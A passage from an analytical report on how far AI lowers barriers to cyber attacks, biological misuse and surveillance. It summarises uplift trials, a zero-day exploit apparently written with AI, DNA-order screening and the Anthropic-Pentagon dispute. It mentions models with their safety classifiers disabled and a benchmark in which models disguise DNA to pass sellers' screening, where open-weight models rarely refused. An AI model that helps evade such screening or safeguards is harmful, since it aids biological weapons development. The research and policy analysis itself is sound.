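If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a victim pays $1,000 and collection costs $600, an attempt earns $4 on average before the cost of making it. An attacker whose time costs $200 per attempt would lose money, but one using an agent that costs $1 per attempt would profit. If victims could pay only $500, attacks would lose money even if the agent were free. Cheap agents make many more small targets profitable to attack, but the cost of collection still sets a minimum size. Zhuo and colleagues assume that labour is the attacker's main constraint and that the attacker can automate "monetization" as well as the break-in. If they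 are right, the collection cost $m$ also falls, which lowers the minimum size.

Spies and saboteurs have no proceeds to cash out, so banks and launderers aren't a barrier to them. The case for access as the main limit is weakest for these attackers.

### An exploit that needed a password

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminal groups had planned to use this one on a large scale against a popular tool for managing computer systems. The code's textbook style and an invented severity score pointed to an AI model, though probably not Google's own. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

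The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services make after a user enters a password. It worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals still needed an outside asset, though probably not a scarce one. Florêncio and Herley found passwords plentiful in 2011, and two-factor authentication exists largely because criminals steal so many. The exploit would have made stolen passwords more valuable by removing the second check. The scarce input was the ability to find the flaw, which AI apparently supplied.

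This is fairly strong evidence against treating access as the main limit on hacking, although the attack never took place, so we don't know how much money the criminals would have made. The case also dates from early in a year of rapid progress. At the start of 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed best scores of 12.5 per cent on a test of AI attacks on known software flaws and 28.9 per cent on a test that required agents to trigger flaws in large programs. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

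AI agents have also begun to run parts of real intrusions. Google reported that a suspected China-linked group had used them against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One system kept a record of the targets' exposed computers and decided which scanning tool to use next. A second, made up of several agents, looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. People did little of this work, which covered only the search for a way in.

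An attacker also needs servers or other machines to work from. The China-linked group APT27 used Gemini to more quickly develop software that probably manages a network of relay devices, which hides where an attack comes from. The software supported mobile Wi-Fi devices and routers. Gemini could help write it, but the group had to buy or hijack the devices. A well-funded state can do this easily, while a newcomer may have to rent them from other criminals.

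### SaferAI's risk model

The most detailed attempt to separate these inputs is SaferAI's December 2025 risk model, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It covers nine scenarios: phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, break-ins by people who sell access to others, attacks that flood websites with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage. In each, expected annual harm is the product of four factors:

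$$\text{harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

SaferAI first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then took part in a Delphi study, making separate estimates and revising them after discussion, but they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five kinds of expert, and one human reviewer checked for implausible answers.

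In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and partly because they gave ranges that were too narrow. These two results probably reflect the method more than the effect of AI.

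No single factor dominated across the scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. This partly supports the view that access still matters. But if access limited hacking as strongly as it limited sales through spam, AI would have had little effect in most of the scenarios.

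Many ransomware attackers are affiliates, who break into companies using software and services from a larger gang. When discussing attacks on small firms, some of the human experts said that being accepted as an affiliate was harder than learning the techniques, and one gang had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that is already public, but some argued that victims take a threat more seriously if it comes from a gang with a known name and a website where it publishes stolen data.

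Some of the simulated experts thought AI would enable well-organised groups that lacked technical skill to carry out attacks. Others thought the real barriers were organisation, criminal contacts, a willingness to take risks and about $1 million in resources. The experts agreed that weak AI would bring in few new attackers, but their expectations for the strongest AI ranged from a modest change to a transformation.

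The model's own starting figures suggest that technical skill leaves more room for improvement than the argument about affiliates implies. Without AI, the attacker has roughly these chances of completing each step, given success at the one before:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain wider permissions | 70% |
| Spread through the network | 65% |
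| Lock the files | 80% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% |

About 11 per cent of attacks get through the first five, technical steps, and about 3 per cent end in a payment. These figures leave out steps that nearly always succeed. If AI made those five steps certain to succeed, 30 per cent of attacks would end in a payment, about nine times as many. If every victim paid but the success rate of the technical steps stayed the same, payments would only triple.

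AI is unlikely to make every technical step certain to succeed. The simulated experts attributed many failures to the target's defences, such as separate networks and offline backups. They also thought ransom size depends mainly on what the victim can afford. But they may have been too cautious, since the human experts expected much larger increases in total harm for this scenario, in some cases by a factor of more than ten.

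SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Several scenarios depend on social engineering (tricking people), but neither of the two tests SaferAI used to measure AI's abilities covered that skill. The October 2025 results are also out of date. In the model, harm rises considerably further once AI can reliably solve every task in both tests, and that case is now probably the better guide.

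### The binding constraint in each crime

| Crime | Input that probably binds now | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of counterfeit goods through spam | Bank accounts that accept card payments | Strong, but from 2011 and 2012 |
| Theft with stolen bank passwords | Mules and other receiving accounts | Good for American consumers in 2011, indirect since |
| Romance and investment scams | Accounts that can receive money and keep it | Moderate; AI and cryptocurrency both ease the shortage |
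| Ransomware by newcomers | Partners and a credible name | Disputed among experts |
| Ransomware by established gangs | Skilled labour and the victims' defences | Moderate |
| Espionage and sabotage | Skill and the target's defences | Moderate; there is no payment to collect |

Advertising is not in the table because scammers can use their profits to buy more of it. A shortage of advertising accounts could still limit scams if platforms checked advertisers more strictly.

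The difference between newcomers and established gangs matters most for hacking, because a newcomer with an excellent model may break into a company but be unable to make a credible ransom demand or launder the payment.

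## How far do materials, equipment and hands-on skill limit biological misuse?

A hacker can do almost everything at a keyboard, but someone who wants to use a pathogen as a weapon has to produce it in a laboratory. They face three barriers. They need information, such as which method to use and what to do when a step fails. They need tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey, such as keeping a culture free of contamination. And they need physical access to materials, equipment and somewhere to work.

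AI models mainly lower the information barrier. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology, and thinks models can also replace some knowledge that used to require decades of experience. If so, models also weaken the tacit knowledge barrier, and physical access may become the main limit.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers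 switched off.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff set goals but gave no technical instruction, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Very few people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 with models did so, or 5.2 per cent, compared with five of the 76 without, or 6.6 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

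| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The trial supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so it didn't test whether a novice could obtain materials or set up a workplace. Even with this provided, 144 of the 153 participants failed, so access to a laboratory is not enough for most novices, at least within 156 hours of work. A determined attacker could spend longer, but would also have to combine the steps into one project, which the trial didn't require.

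### Nine successes

The trial's main result has a P value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76 per cent of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence that models help novices complete the core tasks, but it is also weak evidence that they don't, because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's.

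Hong and colleagues calculate that the true success rate with models could plausibly be from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without them. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

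More people got through the intermediate steps, so these give a clearer picture. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. From this they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further, even if only slightly. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

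### On the computer and at the bench

Novices did much better with models on tasks that required no physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of problems that experts attempted.

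The models were largely the same as in the Active Site trial, so newer technology doesn't explain the different results. In one exercise, both groups received the key scientific paper for a virology problem, and the group with models did no better than the group without. The paper probably already provided what a model would have found, which suggests that the models' contribution was finding such information. A missing instruction and some refusals make the exercise's result less reliable.

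Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their evidence is much stronger for expertise than for tacit knowledge because the study involved no hands-on laboratory work, and they leave open whether the gains carry over to a laboratory. They also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were ignoring or misapplying some good advice.

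### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A reanalysis from November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on the obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies, that the Active Site participants knew what to do but couldn't do it. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND went back through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task.

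Of the 77 people with models, 60 asked for materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of them used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, and since only 12 people completed the task, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right.

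Choosing the DNA requires no manual skill, so these failures came from poor information. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think a new trial might find more uplift. The 41 per cent success rate among the 29 people who chose the right DNA may overstate how well the others would have done with it, because those 29 may also have been more careful workers. Even with a workable plan, 17 of them failed.

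Newer models still make mistakes that a beginner wouldn't notice. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of how well models plan this type of work, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6 per cent. It produced an acceptable protocol 27 per cent of the time, and 14 of 50 protocol tasks were still unsolved after ten attempts. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, with errors that only an experienced biologist would spot. The trial's DNA task was simpler than most real ones, so current models could do well on it and still mislead novices on other tasks.

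No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet. The nearest substitute is a survey of 77 forecasters and experts, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the group with models to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. After seeing the results, respondents predicted that 7 per cent of people with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These later predictions predate the reanalysis, so they may be too low.

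The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent after they saw the results. If a future trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, the median would be 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double their initial estimate of the risk, presumably because they expect other obstacles, or other causes of outbreaks, to matter as well.

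### How long it takes to learn laboratory skills

"Tacit knowledge" covers everything from a steady hand to the judgement of a senior virologist. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate these skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a written protocol from start to finish | Weeks to months |
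| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The times are estimates by SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that biosecurity policy therefore relies too heavily on inexperience to prevent misuse. They point out that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in a competition to engineer new biological systems.

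The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which takes clean technique and a trained eye. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed. But success rates fell sharply on the DNA and virus tasks. Bad advice explains part of the drop, and the trial's eight weeks are at the short end of the times in the table. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

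Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that the need for tacit knowledge gives a false sense of security. One of their examples, a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a bomb, shows that a motivated amateur can learn difficult practical work alone. It is less clear that this holds for work with viruses, which need living cells that can die or become contaminated.

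*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues, by contrast, that threat assessments overrate written knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge, the difficulty of joining the stages of a weapons programme, and the need for a lasting organisation. None of the studies of novices covers the last two obstacles. For example, a person who passed every task in the Active Site trial would have made a small amount of harmless virus in somebody else's laboratory.

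### Novices or experts?

Most studies of AI and biology test novices, which some critics consider a mistake. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more for the gravest risks and will come before its help to novices. Experts already have the hands-on skill and often the laboratory, so good advice may be all they lack. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so the same improvement in a plan also adds more to an expert's chance than to a novice's.

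One reply is that experts need the advice less, because their plans were probably sound already. Experts gained little in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though the model they used is now very old. There are also far fewer experts than novices, and many experts work among colleagues who might notice something odd. If hardly any experts want to cause mass harm, a small uplift to a very large number of novices could matter more.

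Advice on new methods is better evidence for the critics' view. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard laboratory reaction, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. The changes were new, and even a skilled worker might not have thought of them. But the researchers compared the results with those of the standard method, not with what scientists looking for improvements without a model would achieve, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift.

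A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts much of the criticism. The co-author says the trial directly covers only one threat, a novice who can't do the laboratory work without help, and calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now. Those would be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running.

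The choice between novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. Jia and her co-authors cite an estimate that the United States awarded 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees in 2022. Many of those graduates can do laboratory work but lack the judgement that takes years to develop. Good advice might help them more than it helps a novice, who can't act on it, or an expert, who may not need it. They also far outnumber experts, and none of the laboratory trials has tested them.

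### Can machines replace the hands?

A machine may be able to make up for a person's lack of practical skill. The first step is to obtain the DNA, and a benchtop synthesiser can make short pieces of it in the user's own laboratory. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested whether AI agents could design DNA for one of these machines. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, eight models worked with a simulation of the machine's controls. Those released before GPT-5 kept making a small mistake that would have stopped the pieces from fitting together, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably avoided it.

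The researchers also had a sample made from one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein. People assembled it and put it into bacteria, which glowed green. The agent's written instructions needed only minor changes. This is good evidence that a design can work outside the computer, but a gene for one protein is much simpler than a virus, and people with a laboratory did the physical work. Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request that involved DNA from a pathogen. RAND made no serious attempt to get around the refusals, so they don't prove that the safeguards would hold.

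In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) connected a model to a robot. The benchmark, which SecureBio developed, tests whether agents can design pieces of DNA, disguise DNA so that it passes a seller's screening, and write programs for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. All eight models beat the median human expert on all three tasks, and some got perfect scores on the design and robot tasks.

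The experts averaged only 20 to 33 per cent. All had a doctorate or similar experience, but the tasks also required programming, and some of their errors were in the code. A biologist who did the same job by hand might have done better.

In the physical test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for the robot using photographs of the robot's worktop and the instructions that came with the materials. A person loaded the materials and passed error messages back to the model. All three runs produced the intended DNA. The robot did the work of a skilled person for one standard procedure, after somebody else had bought and set up the equipment. The three tasks leave out many of the steps needed to make a virus. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that AI has made some technical steps easier but can't yet automate the whole process.

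The largest demonstration had a peaceful purpose, which was to make a protein cheaply without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 directed experiments in a cloud laboratory, a set of laboratory robots that customers control over the internet. Over six rounds, the model chose the ingredients, the robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent lower than the previous best.

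A person doing what GPT-5 did in the experiment would not have needed to know how to use a pipette. But the experiment covered a single harmless protein, and people still prepared the ingredients and improved the procedures. By November 2026, models were doing more of the work that connects planning to lab machines. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and did the bench work.

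A robot in a private laboratory reduces the need for skill, but its owner still has to buy the materials. A cloud laboratory could reduce the need for both skill and equipment, but a misuser would need an account, and the company can check customers' identities and see every experiment they request. OpenAI's system already rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and a company could screen for dangerous experiments at the same point.

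### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls this supply a critical choke point, because many viral sequences are freely available online but the data alone can't infect anyone. IFP also counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time to secure the supply.

A seller of synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and a specialist reviews any close match. Staff can also confirm that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a plausible reason for the order. The two checks work best together because a sequence that a vaccine laboratory legitimately needs would be alarming in an order from a private address. Harmless organisms share much of their DNA with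 dangerous relatives, so a stricter comparison also delays more legitimate orders and costs the seller more.

Not every DNA seller screens orders, and those that do can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere. A trained insider at a respected institution would probably pass the customer check, so screening is weaker against experts than against novices. Screening also works best on sequences that resemble known threats. Of the tasks in *ABC-Bench*, models did worst at disguising DNA, but they still beat the median expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every request to do this, but the open-weight models refused few or none, so the most cautious developers' safeguards can't protect DNA sellers by themselves.

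The law was still catching up at the end of 2025, when neither the United States, the European Union nor the United Kingdom had a general law in force that made every seller screen its orders:

- The American government relied on its funding. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 then gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. That July the government's AI Action Plan called for enforceable screening rules for federally funded institutions and for sellers to share information about suspicious customers.
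- The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers to check both orders and customers, but it needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.
- The British government published guidance in October 2024 that asks sellers to make both checks, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

An American rule tied to research grants does little to constrain a buyer who has no grant. It may still raise standards, because a company that wants university customers has to screen orders and will probably apply the same system to everyone.

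Benchtop machines are a harder problem because their owners can make DNA without placing an order. The manufacturer can check the buyer at the sale, but the machine may later change hands or be shared by a whole building. Regular checks would require the machine to screen each job against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. Both the American framework and the British guidance cover manufacturers of these machines as well as companies that sell DNA. RAND's results make the problem more pressing, since a machine's owner no longer needs to be good at designing DNA. If the machines become cheap and common, rules that cover only orders will become less effective.

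## How far do sensors and machines limit surveillance and physical attacks?

A government that wants to watch its own population usually owns most of what it needs, whereas a person who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials and equipment. Software can recognise a face, follow a phone or summarise a conversation only if somebody supplies the picture, the location records or the messages, so a private person with excellent face-recognition software and one doorbell camera can watch only one street. States and large companies hold most of this data. Police forces run street cameras, telephone companies record where phones connect, and platforms store their users' messages.

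Networked cameras loosen this limit because their owners can share live video over the internet. A police force that persuades 1,000 shopkeepers to share theirs gains a network it didn't have to build, and software can search all the footage at once. Hackers can also break into poorly protected cameras, but they see only the places those cameras cover. Identifying a face also requires named photographs, and governments hold the most complete collections. *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* (Eddington, 2026) cites reporting that American immigration agents have identified protesters in real time. A protester who photographed the agents could search social media but not the government's files.

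### Location data for sale

A government can also buy data that it would otherwise need a warrant or its own sensors to collect. Data brokers gather information from phone apps and web browsers and sell it to advertisers. They also sell some of it, including bulk location records, to police and federal agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant*).

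The American Civil Liberties Union sued the Department of Homeland Security for records of these purchases. *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* (Venkatesh and Yu, 2026) describes tools that can list every phone in a chosen area. With one, investigators could pick out phones near popular border crossings and see where those phones had been over the previous months. Customs and Border Protection's contracts with one broker in 2019 and 2020 totaled just over $2 million, and a renewal with another company cost nearly $3 million.

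The Supreme Court has ruled that the government needs a warrant to get a phone's location history from a telephone company. According to Just Security, agencies hold that this rule covers only records they force a company to hand over. In a legal memo, one agency also seems to have argued that purchased records are different because they carry a phone's advertising number instead of a name. This distinction is weak, because a phone that spends every night at one address and every day at another can usually be traced to its owner. Research cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in one set of phone records.

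In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban such purchases, but in August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) was still urging Congress to advance it. Until it becomes law, the agency's budget is the main limit on this kind of surveillance.

Private buyers benefit less. A stalker who wants one person's movements may have to pose as a business and buy a large dataset, even though sensitive records sell "for pennies on the open market", as Senator Ron Wyden put it, according to Gizmodo. Any buyer, including an agency, then has to make sense of millions of records, and AI can do much of that work.

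### Identifying anonymous writers

The data that could identify people who post under a pseudonym are already public. An investigator could always read someone's old comments, note a job, a home town and an unusual hobby, and search for a person who fits. This took hours, so investigators reserved it for important targets.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online comments. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's comments and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

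The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose identities Anthropic had concealed in published interviews. They judged nine of its identifications correct and two wrong, though they had no list of the scientists' real names to check against.

A larger test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software first picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and language models then chose the most likely one and checked it. When tuned so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, this method found the correct account for 45.1 per cent of the profiles. An older method that compared lists of employers, cities and similar attributes found 0.1 per cent.

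People who write more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit, researchers split each user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. When the matching was strict enough that 90 per cent of matches were correct, they found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These were fairly easy targets, because someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for people who are, but expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over. Even so, the share of accusations that are correct depends on who is in the searcher's database. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the anonymous writers are in it. The method names the right person for a fraction $t$ of those writers and the wrong person for a fraction $f$. It also names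 somebody for a fraction $g$ of the writers who aren't in the database, and these names are always wrong. The share of names that are correct is then

$$\frac{m\,t}{m\,t + m\,f + (1-m)\,g}$$

If $t$ is 50 per cent, $f$ is 2 per cent and $g$ is 1 per cent (invented rates), about 96 per cent of the names are correct when every writer is in the database. When only one writer in 100 is, the figure drops to 33 per cent, and most of the people named are innocent. A state with a register of its whole population therefore has an advantage over a private searcher, although a longer list also makes the right person harder to pick out. A searcher with a poor database can compensate by naming only the surest matches. In one test where only one writer in 10,000 had a match, the method still found about 9 per cent of the possible matches, and 90 per cent of its guesses were correct.

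Lermen and colleagues think that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. If so, the limit was the investigator's time, and a better model eases it without any new sensor. This is the strongest evidence in surveillance against the claim that access is the main limit, but it comes from researchers' tests and doesn't show that any government has unmasked its critics this way on a large scale. Public text also gives little information about where a person is now, so police who want to make an arrest still need an address or a phone's location.

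### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense has sensors, weapons and the money to buy commercial data. In early 2026 it was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department demanded permission for any lawful use and threatened to stop doing business with the company.

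In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, based his objection to surveillance on the records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations that the government can already buy without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. On this view, the data are already available, and what is missing is the ability to analyse them.

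The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations with Anthropic, considered the two issues "red herrings", according to Pirate Wires. But according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Michael pushed for permission to process commercial data on Americans, including location and browsing histories. Anthropic offered its models for classified intelligence collected under the foreign surveillance law, in return for a binding promise not to process the commercial data. The Pentagon refused, which suggests that it valued the option but doesn't show what it planned to do with the data.

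A defence official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Yet OpenAI had a rough agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the first call, and announced a deal on the evening Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to build in technical safeguards. A government may therefore need a very capable model, but not one from a particular company. One supplier's refusal can delay the government, but would limit it for long only if all the other good suppliers refused too.

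The argument over weapons was different, because Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei said today's models were too unreliable and might endanger soldiers and civilians. If he is right, the quality of the model limits a military that already owns the drones. OpenAI argued that its models couldn't power autonomous weapons because they would run only in the cloud, and such weapons need a model on board. Anthropic had considered the same cloud-only compromise and rejected it, because a model in a distant data centre could still make the decision for a drone connected to it.

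The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld the designation two to one, accepting that heavily restricted models might fail during military operations. In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. If the ruling stands, other AI companies will have more reason to accept a government's terms.

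### Drones, vehicles and robots

Machines let an attacker cause damage without being there. Drones can fly over fences, vehicles can carry heavier loads, and robots can enter places that are dangerous for people. But the attacker has to buy or steal the machine and learn to use it. Batteries and radio links limit its range, and the law restricts where people may fly drones and who may own weapons or explosives.

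AI relieves only some of these shortages. A beginner can already fly a consumer drone with its own controller, so an AI pilot adds little to a single flight. It adds more when one person directs many drones, or when jamming cuts the radio link and onboard software has to keep steering. According to Amodei's statement, partially autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine. But the armies fighting there also have factories, explosives and trained crews, so their experience is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do with the same software.

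Anthropic has tested how well its models can program a robot. In the first phase of *Project Fetch*, in August 2025, eight employees without robotics expertise worked in two teams to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). In the second phase, reported in June 2026 by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved the commands. These are the times for the four tasks that everyone completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera:

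| | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 10 minutes |

The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough. People using the hand controller had managed this with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

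The skill to program an off-the-shelf robot is therefore becoming easier to get, much as happened with the robots in automated laboratories. The robot dog cost $16,900, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*, and better software won't extend its battery life or let it carry more. For most physical attacks by individuals, the machine and whatever it has to carry probably remain harder to get than the skill to control it.

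### Errands for AI agents

An AI agent without a robot can try to hire a person for physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search profiles by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay when someone has done it. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph.

RentAHuman's sign-up figures are large but don't show how much people use the platform. It claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Soon after the launch, when it claimed over 70,000, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One agent's offer of $40 to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants, but the job remained undone, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. A journalist who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, according to the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).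 People, rather than AI agents, write some of the requests, and heise online's *Rent a human* suggests that the sillier ones may have been posted for publicity.

The company's page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists more serious uses, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by an AI, but it doesn't give the number of finished jobs. The parcel errand suggests that willing people aren't scarce. But an agent also has to choose a reliable worker, explain the job, check the result and deal with any problems. Better models may learn to do these things.

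A misuser could hire a worker through a public marketplace for an innocent-looking errand, such as photographing a building, and the worker might never learn its purpose. But the marketplace keeps records of the request and the payment, so this is a risky way to arrange a crime.

### Saboteurs recruited online

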